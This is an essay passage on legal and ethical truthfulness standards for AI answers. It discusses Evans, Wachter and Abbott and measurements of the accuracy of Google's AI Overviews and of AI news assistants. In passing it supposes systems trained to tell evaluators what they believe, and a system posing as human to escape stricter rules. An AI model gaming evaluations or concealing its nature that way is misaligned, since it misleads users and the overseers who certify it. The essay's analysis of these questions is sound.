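Evans and colleagues also point out that the usual penalties don't work on an AI system, because it has no reputation to protect and the people who deployed it can plausibly say they never told it to lie. This shows that somebody else must answer for what it says, but not that its permitted error rate should be lower than a person's. If regulators catch only one violation in ten, they can make the fine ten times larger, or make violations easier to prove, as the negligent-falsehood standard does by not requiring proof of intent. Courts in Georgia and Munich have since considered who answers for false AI statements.

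Finally, restricting AI speech may limit freedom less than restricting human speech. People sometimes need to lie to protect their privacy, and a law against all their false statements would be dangerous if the government abused it. A rule for AI leaves people free to say what they like, but it would prevent some useful falsehoods. A chatbot could still tell stories labelled as fiction and decline to reveal secrets, but it could not lie to reassure someone about a bad haircut.

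This reason weakens as people use AI for more of their reading and writing. If most people learn about a controversy from chatbots, a rule about what chatbots may say affects what people hear, even though it doesn't restrict what people say. Evans and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger. People might come to expect each other to have an AI assistant vouch for whatever they say, which would extend the control of AI speech to human speech.

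### Who decides what is true?

A truthfulness standard needs someone to decide which statements are false, and governments, companies and campaigners would all like to influence that decision. Even evaluators with no agenda can be wrong. Evans and colleagues suggest that a car maker could easily meet the standard when its AI system stated a car's fuel consumption, but that a public health agency might have struggled in mid-2020 if its system had told people that COVID-19 was airborne. A strict evaluator could have penalised that statement even though it was true and important.

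The main reply in "Truthful AI" is that AI systems should be free to express almost any view if they qualify it suitably. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. "Truthful AI" also proposes that evaluators rely more on evidence than on their earlier rulings. It suggests having several evaluating bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia, so that no single group controls the answer, but admits that having more bodies makes it more likely that somebody will capture at least one.

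These safeguards would reduce the danger without removing it. It may be better to apply the standard only to questions with settled answers. As Evans and colleagues say, AI can help to look for a cure for cancer without taking a position on which religion is true. Drug doses and train times are also uncontroversial, and people act on such answers every day. But the standard would then do little about propaganda, one of the things Evans and colleagues hoped it would counter.

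A related problem is that a certificate shows only that a system satisfied its evaluators. Developers would train their systems to pass, and the easiest way to pass is to say what evaluators believe. Usually that will be the truth, but where evaluators share a popular mistake, a system that repeated it would score better than one that corrected it.

### True statements that mislead

Suppose a woman in Britain asks a chatbot whether rice she cooked five days ago is safe to eat. The chatbot replies that, according to the NZ Herald, the US health department allows four to six days. The reply is true, but it leaves out the NHS limit of one day, and she eats the rice.

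Evans and colleagues leave cases like this out of their basic standard. They want AI to be "broadly truthful", which includes not misleading people with true statements, but they think that idea is too vague to enforce. The danger is that a system with a reason to mislead would find ways to do it without lying. If a rule stopped an automated seller from lying about a heater, it could still talk at length about the heater's good points and never mention the fire risk.

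Qualifications can mislead too. If a chatbot that usually sounds confident says that most doctors think a vaccine is safe but that it is unsure, a listener may conclude that something is wrong with the vaccine. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could require a system to state the consensus whenever it disagrees, but that would not prevent this problem, since the chatbot already stated the consensus.

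"Truthful AI" proposes truthfulness amplification as a reply to the wider problem. The user asks a follow-up question, such as whether she would change her mind if she researched the topic for a day. If the first answer was misleading, a truthful system would have to say yes, and a refusal to answer would itself be suspicious. This could work well for professional testers, who can put such questions to a system thousands of times before release. It is less useful to unsuspecting users, who have no reason to ask.

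A rule that punishes falsehoods by their size can also punish less harmful ones more heavily. "Cooked rice keeps for six months" is further from the truth than "cooked rice keeps for six days", so it would get the heavier penalty. But the six-day claim would probably make more people ill, because hardly anyone would believe the six-month one.

### Would certification make people too trusting?

Evans and colleagues accept that people may rely more on certified systems, which would make the occasional falsehood more damaging. They argue that total harm would probably still fall, and that people should take extra precautions when the stakes are high.

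The break-even formula shows when total harm would fall. Suppose an uncertified system gives false answers 10% of the time and wary readers accept 40% of them, producing four false beliefs per hundred questions. If certification halves the error rate to 5% but readers now accept 90% of the errors, the number rises to 4.5. Certification would reduce false beliefs only if it brought the error rate below about 4.4%.

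But wary readers also reject true answers. If they accept true and false answers equally often, they gain 36 true beliefs per hundred questions from the uncertified system and about 86 from the certified one. Fifty extra true beliefs seem worth half an extra false one, unless the false ones concern something like drug doses. So the extra trust a certificate creates is a poor argument against certification in general. It is a better argument for stating on certificates what they cover, since a reader who takes "truthful" to mean "never misleading" will trust the system even in cases the test did not cover.

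### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are more concerned with mistakes that only an expert would notice. They define "careless speech" as text that answers a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take to be true, and that has at least one of seven faults. The text may be inaccurate, rely on one-sided sources, leave out vital context, give no sign of uncertainty, cite no sources, cite sources it isn't based on, or summarise its sources wrongly.

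In December 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was asked why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. He hadn't been, but Bing invented a scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article. The article discussed the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump, and Bing had confused the two men. A rule against negligent falsehoods would probably catch this error, but it would be less likely to catch a one-sided history lesson in which every sentence was true.

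The error rate depends heavily on which definition is used. American guidance supports the bare answer "three to four days" to the question about rice, so an evaluator might pass it as true. By Wachter and colleagues' definition, it has three faults: it omits the stricter British advice, doesn't indicate that experts disagree and cites nothing. Many web pages have the same faults. A regulator who counted them in AI answers but not in the pages those answers replaced would make AI look worse than it is.

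Wachter and colleagues also disagree with Evans and colleagues about refusals. Evans's group would almost always let a system decline to answer. Wachter's group point out that if chatbots refuse to discuss genocide or violence against minorities, those events may begin to disappear from the history that people learn. They think the main harms build up slowly across society, as errors spread and majority accounts crowd out the rest, so the harms are hard to measure and almost impossible for one person to sue over.

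"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" (2024) surveyed European Union law and found few such duties, most of which applied only to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. A chatbot that gives medical advice falls between a medical website and a doctor, and the rules for neither quite fit it. The closest precedent the paper found was a 2013 German ruling on Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" beside a businessman's name. The Federal Court of Justice decided that Google did not have to check its suggestions in advance, but had to act once it knew that one violated somebody's rights.

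Wachter and colleagues want the law to go further and require AI companies to minimise careless speech. Companies would have to make their models more accurate, draw on a wider range of sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public in contentious topics. No single body would decide what is true.

This is a duty to take care, with no maximum error rate. It makes sense for harms that nobody can count, and it resembles the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule. But Wachter and colleagues accept that people can justifiably disagree about whether an answer is careless, so a court would struggle to decide when a company had done enough. Their list of faults is probably more useful for designing tests than for setting penalties.

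### Abbott's case for equal treatment

The part of Abbott's argument most relevant to AI answers is about accidents. Under the rule of negligence, a driver who hits a child who has run into the road is liable only if a reasonable person would have avoided the child. Manufacturers face strict liability, which makes them responsible for harm from a defective machine even if nobody behaved badly. Strict liability usually makes people safer, because manufacturers are in the best position to improve their products.

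Holding a machine to a stricter standard can increase harm when it replaces a more dangerous person. Suppose human advisers would make 50 harmful mistakes in answering a set of questions, and an AI system would make 30. If the company must pay for all 30, while the advisers pay only for mistakes that a reasonable person would have avoided, the AI system could be more expensive despite being safer. If the company then withdraws it, the advisers would make 20 more harmful mistakes than the system would have. Abbott would apply the negligence rule to both, so the manufacturer would pay if a court found that the machine's action would have been negligent had a person done it.

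Abbott favors treating people and machines equally because he thinks people are better off when the law lets the better performer win, not because he thinks machines deserve fairness. Equal treatment can also count against AI. American businesses pay taxes on wages that they don't pay on software, so a company may save money by replacing a worker with a chatbot that does the job no better. Abbott would end that advantage. He treats neutrality as a default that lawmakers may abandon for good reasons, such as transparency or accountability.

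The human standard would also rise. Abbott thinks that once self-driving cars almost never crash, courts should compare human drivers with them. A driver who hit a child would then be liable if an AI system would have stopped in time. The same reasoning could apply to advice, so a doctor who misremembered a dose might be negligent if any good AI system would have given the right one.

The argument depends on knowing that the machine is better. Abbott cites a 2017 study reporting that IBM's Watson outperformed the standard way of choosing cancer treatments based on a patient's genes, and took about ten minutes to do work that could take a team of experts 160 hours. He adds that Watson's performance has been controversial. We can only be as sure that withholding a tool does harm as the evidence that it beats what people already use allows, and it seems fair to ask the company that sells the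 tool to provide that evidence.

Equal treatment is also harder to apply to answers than to driving. We hold all drivers to much the same standard, but we expect more from a pharmacist than from a neighbour, and a chatbot may take the place of either. If the law compared it with the neighbour, most of its mistakes would have no legal consequences, because people are rarely liable for casual errors. Comparing one machine's mistake with one person's also ignores how many people will hear the machine's. But Evans and colleagues acknowledge that, under unequal rules, a system might pose as a human to escape the stricter standard. They suggest a certificate that neither people nor uncertified systems could convincingly claim to hold.

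### How far apart are the two proposals?

Like Abbott, Evans and colleagues judge the act regardless of what the machine was thinking, make people or companies pay, and expect standards to rise as AI improves. The two proposals differ over whom to compare the AI system with. Suppose a system overlooks a rare drug interaction that most competent doctors would also miss, but that most rival systems would catch. The company would not be liable under Abbott's rule, but the answer would be a negligent falsehood under Evans and colleagues' rule.

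In this case the stricter rule seems better. If it drives the weaker system off the market, patients lose little, because they can use a rival that catches the interaction. If no AI system could have caught the interaction, the answer was not negligent and the company pays nothing. The negligent-falsehood rule therefore avoids most of the harm that worries Abbott.

An absolute minimum does not avoid this problem. Take the earlier example, in which ranked links leave readers with ten false beliefs per hundred questions. An AI system that errs 8% of the time, with readers accepting 90% of its errors, would leave them with 7.2. If a rule delays its release for a year, until the company has reduced its errors to 5%, readers have 2.8 more false beliefs per hundred questions during that year than if the system had been released immediately. Afterwards, the improved system leaves them with 4.5.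 If the company would never have made the improvement without the rule, that is 2.7 fewer than the original system would have left, and the gain makes up for the delay after a little more than a year. If the company would have made the improvement anyway, readers gain nothing from the delay.

So the case for a minimum standard depends on whether companies would improve without one. Evans and colleagues doubt that the market will do enough, because customers who don't notice a falsehood can't choose a product that avoids it. Their argument is more convincing for rice and drug interactions than for train times, where customers discover an error within the hour.

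### What an expert owes the listener

If the standard depends on whom the AI system replaces, it matters whether people treat the system as an expert. A common view in philosophy is that speakers must know something to have the right to assert it. In *Assertion and Isolated Secondhand Knowledge* (2011), Jennifer Lackey argues that knowledge is not always enough. In one of her examples, a cancer specialist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this because a reliable colleague told her, but she hasn't seen the test results and can't explain them. Lackey thinks the specialist should not have made the assertion on that basis, because her patient is entitled to expect that she can explain and defend a diagnosis.

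By that standard, an AI system could diagnose a patient correctly and still fall short if it could not give the grounds for its diagnosis. A plausible explanation would not be enough, since the system might have made it up. A system that says "the Food Standards Agency advises 24 hours" and links to the page has less to justify, because it reports someone else's advice and lets the reader check. Lackey's argument therefore supports requiring better grounds for AI assertions rather than fewer errors.

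AI systems may also not be capable of assertion. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that a system asserts something only if its output has the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it for getting things wrong. They think that language models trained further for correctness fail the second condition, though they may meet the first. This agrees with the point that a chatbot has no reputation to lose. The company is still responsible, because a reader can form a false belief whether or not the sentence was an assertion.

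Companies encourage people to treat their systems as experts, so they can hardly ask us to judge those systems as we would a neighbour. Wachter and colleagues found that Microsoft had compared Bing to having "a research assistant" at your side, but warned elsewhere that its answers might be wrong. The German court's reasoning about autocomplete suggests that such a warning may not count for much. Google's suggestions came largely from what other people had typed, but the court accepted that users would still expect them to have some real connection with the name they searched for.

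## Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are probably the most widely read AI answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports that they reach 2.5 billion people a month. They appear above the ranked links, so readers can still scroll down to the old source. When people complained about errors in 2024, Google defended the overviews by comparing them with featured snippets, an earlier kind of direct answer that had caused problems for a decade.

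### From ten links to one answer

For years, Google answered questions with a page of about ten links. By 2014 it was also copying a passage from one of the linked pages into a box at the top, which it called a featured snippet. Some snippets were absurd, including one that described Barack Obama as king of the United States. After the trade publication Search Engine Land reported that mistake, Google began quoting the report as its source for the claim.

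Search Engine Land's founder, Danny Sullivan, returned to the subject in 2017 in *Google's "One True Answer" problem*. By then, snippets had listed several US presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan, without conclusive evidence, and claimed that Obama was planning a coup. Fortune (2017) reported another snippet, taken from a fundamentalist website, that called the disappearance of the dinosaurs a myth used to indoctrinate children. Searchers could scroll past the coup snippet to an ABC News story debunking the rumour, but Google's smart speaker gave only the false answer.

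Sullivan accepted that bad pages would sometimes appear among the ten links, but he objected to Google picking one of them and presenting it as the best answer available. Hapgood's *Google Should Be More Than Family Feud* (2017) raises a similar worry and compares Google to a game show in which contestants win by guessing what most people say, whether or not it is true.

Google replied that an algorithm chose the passages, that the content came from other websites, and that it quickly removed snippets that broke its policies once it knew about them. Sullivan doubted that enough people would report them, because people who ask whether Obama is planning a coup may like being told that he is, and those who would object probably never run the search. He still expected Google to keep giving direct answers because they were useful. He had once asked the speaker, while standing at the fridge, whether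 his guinea pig could eat grapes, and it answered immediately.

*The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2021) describes direct answers as a trade-off. Users seem to prefer them, but the drawbacks for both users and search engine developers are greater than one might expect. One possible drawback is that people who would have compared several pages now read one passage and accept more of its errors.

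Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. A search snippet quotes one page, whereas a language model writes an overview from several pages and links to them. An overview can therefore be wrong because a page was wrong or because the model misrepresented a correct page. This also makes it harder for Google to say that the content came from somebody else. A court in Munich has since considered who is responsible for such text.

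### "On par" with snippets

Within weeks, people were sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks and sticking cheese to pizza with glue. In a blog post that May, *AI Overviews*, Google traced the rock advice to a satirical article that a geological software provider had republished, and suggested that the glue advice came from a discussion forum. It also said that, in its own tests, the accuracy of overviews was "on par with another popular feature in Search", meaning featured snippets.

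This is a comparative standard, with snippets as the baseline. 9to5Google pointed out at the time that Google had shared no data to support the claim. According to Search Engine Journal, Google made the same claim in January 2026, when the Guardian asked about errors in health overviews.

Using snippets as the baseline has some merit, but only where an overview replaces a snippet. Both give a single answer at the top of the page, so readers probably accept errors in them about equally often. If so, equal error rates would lead to roughly equal numbers of false beliefs. Google designed overviews for complex questions that used to take several searches, and for those questions the baseline is the links people would have opened.

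Being on par with snippets could also mean being wrong quite often. *Google's AI Overviews face accuracy questions across multiple studies* mentions an audit of questions about baby care and pregnancy, in which overviews and snippets were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. If "inconsistent" means that they could not both be right, at least one was wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 33%. If they were equally accurate, each was wrong at least 16.5% of the time. That minimum is lower if some inconsistencies were only differences in what each answer left out.

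Google also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview had produced a violation of its content policies. This figure is weak evidence of accuracy because those policies cover harmful and obscene material, and an overview that gives the wrong year for a battle doesn't violate them.

Google set a stricter test in a later document, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Overviews should appear only where they add something "beyond what people might already get on Search" and where Google has high confidence in their quality. An overview only as good as the existing results would fail, although the added benefit could be speed instead of accuracy.

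### The New York Times test

In April 2026, the New York Times published the best-known independent measurement of the overviews' accuracy, which it had asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to carry out. The article also appears in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Oumi tested Google with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with known answers that OpenAI had compiled for testing AI systems. It ran the test in October 2025, when the overviews used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, so the error rate fell by two-fifths.

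Some of the errors came from the sources. One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The correct year is 1986, and the linked Wikipedia page gave both. The model introduced other errors itself. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google reported no record of his induction but linked to the organisation's list of members, which included him.

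The links sometimes exposed a mistake. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. A Daily Mail headline directly below it was about the mystery surrounding that death. But not every reader checks the links. Sabrina Ortiz, a reporter who covers AI, admits in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that she usually trusts whatever the AI tells her, despite her boyfriend's pleas to "actually Google it".

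Google said the analysis had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It prefers a smaller version of the test whose answers it has checked. In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (2026), Oumi's Stefan Webb answers the first objection by pointing out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points.

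The second objection is better. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed in screening, so a 9% error rate on SimpleQA probably overstates the error rate on ordinary factual searches. But Oumi marked only the answer to the question asked, so an overview that gave the right year for the museum but the wrong street counted as correct.

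The Decoder also points out that the test has no baseline. It doesn't show whether people using the ordinary results would have got more answers right, which we would need to know to apply a comparative standard. (NPR has made a comparison of that kind.) Overviews that are right 91% of the time would meet an absolute limit of one error in ten and fail a limit of one in twenty, but without a baseline we can't tell whether they would meet a comparative standard.

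### Why "unsupported" doesn't mean "false"

Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the overviews' claims. The Times reported that the share of correct answers with incomplete support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Webb shows that this comparison used only 158 questions and that the percentages are shares of all overviews, including incorrect ones. As shares of correct overviews, they would be about 42% and 60%. The rise is still unlikely to be due to chance. In a larger sample of 1,609 overviews from February, 39% were correct with every claim supported, 52% were correct with at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong.

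*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a much bigger study, found that the cited pages supported the overviews' claims more often. Between March and April 2026, the researchers sent Google 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States and got 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to help split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and to check each claim against the full text of the cited pages. The model labelled 11.0% of the claims unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

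Human checkers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, but Xu and colleagues did not collect the text of social media pages. If those pages supported every claim marked unsupported that might have come from them, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

*Does the Citation Matter?* arrived at a far worse figure for health questions.

| Study | Questions | What the checker read | Unsupported claims |
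|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Difficult trivia | The passages that the links pointed to | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, half of them about sport | The full text of cited pages | 11.0% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Long health questions | Cited pages, excluding statements with no citation | About 43% |

Differences in subject can't explain all of this. Health was the best category in Xu and colleagues' data, with 94.8% of claims supported, although they had only 74 health overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* used questions much longer than typical searches. Its checking software was also stricter than human readers, but the 43% figure already accounts for that. Anyone setting a limit on unsupported claims would first have to specify the questions and the checker.

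An unsupported claim may well be true. One overview in Xu and colleagues' study said that a company called AXS was selling tickets to the Coachella festival. The claim counted as unsupported because none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. In the climate category, fewer than half of the claims had support, mainly because people were asking about the weather. Google had taken the temperatures from a live feed, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

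A supported claim can also be false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post declaring himself the winner of an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists who are good at eating hot dogs, and cited his win. The claim would have passed a check for support because it matched his post. The Miami Herald article quotes him as saying that Google repeated his website "as though it was God's own truth".

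Support may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy. *Does the Citation Matter?* compared the share of supported statements in each overview with its score on marking criteria written by doctors, and found no relationship. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. However, Oumi's figures may show a modest relationship, since about two-thirds of the claims in correct overviews had support, compared with about half in incorrect ones.

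Missing support takes away the reader's chance to check a claim. Magnus's best reason for using a chatbot alongside other sources was that it might point to good ones quickly. A reader who follows a link and can't find the claim has to start searching again, and she can't tell whether the claim is true but badly sourced or made up by Google's model. She is then more likely to accept a false claim even after trying to check it. Poor support can therefore raise error acceptance even while the error rate is falling, as it was between Oumi's two tests.

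### Are the cited sites better than the links?

The websites that overviews cited in Xu and colleagues' study were, on average, more credible than those in the other first-page results. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites, the overviews' sources averaged 0.73 and the ordinary results averaged 0.61. This is in large part because half of the first-page links led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations.

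But hardly anyone reads a whole page of results. When Xu and colleagues looked only at the top link, ordinary results scored 0.78 for credibility and the overviews 0.74. Ordinary results were still slightly more credible for the top three links, and the two were almost level for the top five. The overviews scored higher only when the comparison included all ten links. Google's overviews therefore draw on slightly less credible sites than someone who opens only the first link would see, but more credible ones than someone who reads all ten would. The differences near the top are small, and the score covers only about half of the links and three-fifths of the citations.

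For health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* compared the overviews' sources with the top five links. The links did better on four of six quality measures, such as whether a page named a qualified author or an official publisher and whether it disclosed its funding. The differences were again small. Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and government health services, than the ordinary results did.

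### The argument from scale

The Times calculated that, with more than 5 trillion searches a year, Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That number depends on how many searches show an overview. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, so with an error rate of 9%:

571 million × 13.7% with an overview × 9% wrong ≈ 7 million wrong answers an hour

571 million × 50% with an overview × 9% wrong ≈ 26 million wrong answers an hour

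The 13.7% figure comes from Xu and colleagues. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed 50% and calculated 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour.

None of these inputs represents Google's searches as a whole. Trending searches are often just the name of a team or an actor, and those rarely produce an overview. In Xu and colleagues' data, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced one, compared with 9.5% of other searches. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 96.4% of the health questions did. The 9% error rate comes from trivia questions that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. Multiplying it by a display rate for a different kind of search could give a result several times too high or too low.

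Even an exact count of wrong answers wouldn't be enough to set the standard, because ranked links operate at the same scale. At the lower display rate, 78 million searches an hour show an overview. If the links would have given 12% of those people a wrong answer, that would be 9.4 million wrong answers an hour, so overviews that produced 7 million would be an improvement despite the large total. In the break-even formula, the number of searches multiplies both sides and cancels out.

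Sullivan made a similar calculation for featured snippets in 2017. Google was handling over 5 billion searches a day, so if 15% showed a snippet, it was giving about 750 million direct answers a day. He used the number to argue that people could not check all the answers by hand, which is a sounder use of it. High volume also means that work on accuracy benefits more people. At the lower display rate for AI Overviews, cutting the error rate by one percentage point would prevent about 780,000 wrong answers an hour.

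### One error in place of many

The better argument from scale is that an overview can give everyone the same wrong answer. Suppose five members of a family each look up how long cooked rice keeps, and each has a 10% chance of getting the wrong answer. If they read different pages whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If they all read the same overview, it is one in ten. The average number of wrong answers is 0.5 in both cases, but when they read different pages, at least one of them will almost certainly have the right answer and can correct the others.

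The break-even formula does not account for this difference. The difference is a reason to want fewer errors from a source that everyone shares, even if that source is as accurate on average as the ones it replaces.

The strength of this reason depends on how much the overviews have in common. Google's system may write a new answer for each search, and two people who ask the same question seconds apart may get one right answer and one wrong one, according to the Miami Herald article. The family might then disagree after all. But varying answers are harder to correct, because others may be unable to reproduce a mistake that someone reports.

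Ranked links never gave people independent information either, because people who type the same words see much the same results, and many open the top one. Xu and colleagues found that the five most common websites supplied 47% of the links on the first page and 20% of the overviews' citations. This suggests that overviews draw on a wide range of sources, though the evidence is weaker than it looks because a website like YouTube has millions of pages that contradict each other. The range narrows when the model turns about eight sources into one text.

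Google can correct an error in an overview for every user, but it first has to learn that the answer did harm. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health advice hurts somebody, no record exists outside the company's platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Google accepts feedback on its overviews, but only Google sees it, and somebody who followed bad advice may never connect the advice with the harm.

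### Health advice and "Your Money or Your Life"

Google has long set stricter rules for web pages on topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life", such as health and finance, where bad information can do serious damage. It instructs the people who rate its search results to expect more of these pages, and its ranking system favours academic and government sites on health. In its 2025 document, Google promises an "even higher bar" for overviews on these topics.

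That standard applies to the sources, requiring supporting information from reliable and trustworthy websites. A model can still misreport one of these websites or leave out important information.

In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that overviews were putting people at risk. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". MediaPost's *AI Needs To Stop Rewarding Guesses* explains that this advice could lead to malnutrition. Another overview gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people with serious liver disease might have concluded that they were healthy. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), a third listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which it isn't,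 and the mental health charity Mind called some advice on psychosis and eating disorders "very dangerous".

Google answered that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of overviews were factual and helpful. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* gives a fuller version of the reply, in which Google said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and felt that they linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. Google added that the overview on pancreatic cancer cited Johns Hopkins University, among others, and detailed different types of fatty food because the right diet depends on the patient.

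Most of this defends the sources, but the complaint was about the advice. Linking to a good hospital doesn't help a patient who stops eating the calories she needs. The point about individual patients is fairer, but it could equally be a reason not to show a general answer at the top of the page.

Nine days after its first report, the Guardian reported that Google had removed some of the health overviews (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). According to MediaPost, slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), still produced overviews about the liver tests. Google could correct the answer to one wording for everyone at once, but patients word their searches differently.

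Gregory's later Guardian article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, accuses the company of playing down warnings that its medical advice may be wrong. The Irish Examiner's article of the same title quotes an expert who thinks disclaimers matter because they "disrupt this automatic trust". If that is right, a prominent warning would lead users to accept fewer errors without making any overview more accurate.

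The Guardian's cases show that dangerous errors occurred, but not how common they were, because reporters and charities went looking for them. Nobody recorded what the same patients would have read in the links below the overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* comes closer to providing a rate. For 2,065 of its questions, doctors had written down in advance specific inaccurate or harmful claims that a good answer should avoid, such as advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews made at least one such claim in answering 22.2% of these questions. They did better in emergencies, telling people to seek care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases, but not in the other 21 or so.

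The 22.2% rate applies to questions where doctors had foreseen a particular mistake, so the rate for all health searches is probably lower. No one graded the top five links by the same criteria, and they might have contained the same harmful claims. The share of overviews that cited no source rose with the question's risk, from 6.4% for low-risk questions to 17.6% for high-risk ones. The gap was smaller for short questions, but a "higher bar" for sources should produce the opposite pattern.

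The study recommends holding overviews at least to the standards Google already uses to rank health pages, and turning overviews off when a question is too complex or risky. This standard is still comparative, but its baseline is much better than featured snippets.

British health charities want the government to set the standard. In November 2026, 115 organisations signed an open letter, according to the Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*. Liver UK (2026), one of the signatories, says the letter calls for safety standards for AI health information, answers that draw on trusted UK sources, and monitoring of the effects on patients. Liver UK's summary gives no maximum error rate, but using UK sources would still change some answers. For example, someone in Leeds who asked how long leftover rice keeps would get the British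 limit of one day, even if most websites give three or four.

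## Tests that put the same questions to AI systems and search engines

Oumi's test of Google's overviews had no baseline, and neither did most of the best-known audits of AI answers about news. A few researchers have put the same questions to AI systems and to search engines. Chatbots have mostly done better, but how much better depends on what the researchers assumed a person would take from a page of links.

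### Audits of AI answers alone

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer.

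The researchers used only excerpts for which Google listed the original article among its first three results, because they wanted to know how AI tools handle a task that is easy with ordinary search. The tools did badly, but this selection fixed Google's score at 100% in advance. Suppose Google and a chatbot could each find 80% of all articles, and their failures were unrelated. On the articles Google can find, the chatbot would score 80% against Google's 100% and look worse, even though the two are equally good. This can't explain Grok 3's poor score unless Google also misses nearly all news articles when given an excerpt, which seems unlikely.

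The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with more ordinary questions. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found that 45% had at least one significant problem.

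That figure combines several kinds of fault. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's, a far higher rate than any other assistant's. The closest figure to an error rate is the 20% of answers with significant inaccuracies, meaning ones that could materially mislead the reader. The four assistants differed little on this measure, ranging from 18% to 22%. In late May 2025, three of them told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still pope, and one of the three, Copilot, also gave the date of his death.

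The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round mostly used paid versions of the assistants, which should have made it harder to improve on, but the second had fewer questions about breaking news, which are difficult for assistants.

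The assistants have changed a good deal since then. The EBU still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026 when it called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A newer audit by Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

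### The missing baseline

We can't tell from these percentages whether people would have been better off with a search engine or a newspaper. Wikipedia's four errors per article in *Nature*'s survey would have sounded bad without Britannica's three for comparison. The EBU study has no comparable figure, because its journalists didn't apply the same criteria to their own broadcasters' articles or to the pages a search would have returned. They marked answers down for leaving out context that a non-expert would need, and many news articles might lose marks for that too.

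The EBU's journalists didn't know which assistant had produced an answer, but they knew that all the answers came from AI. One remedy would be to mix in some human-written summaries of the same stories.

The EBU accepts that all media organisations occasionally make the same types of error as AI assistants, but argues that media organisations have robust processes to identify, acknowledge and correct them, and that assistants need the same accountability. This is a reason to ask for better corrections, and it would still apply if assistants and broadcasters made equally many mistakes. The EBU also says that deciding what level of performance is "good enough" will become more pressing, but it doesn't suggest a level.

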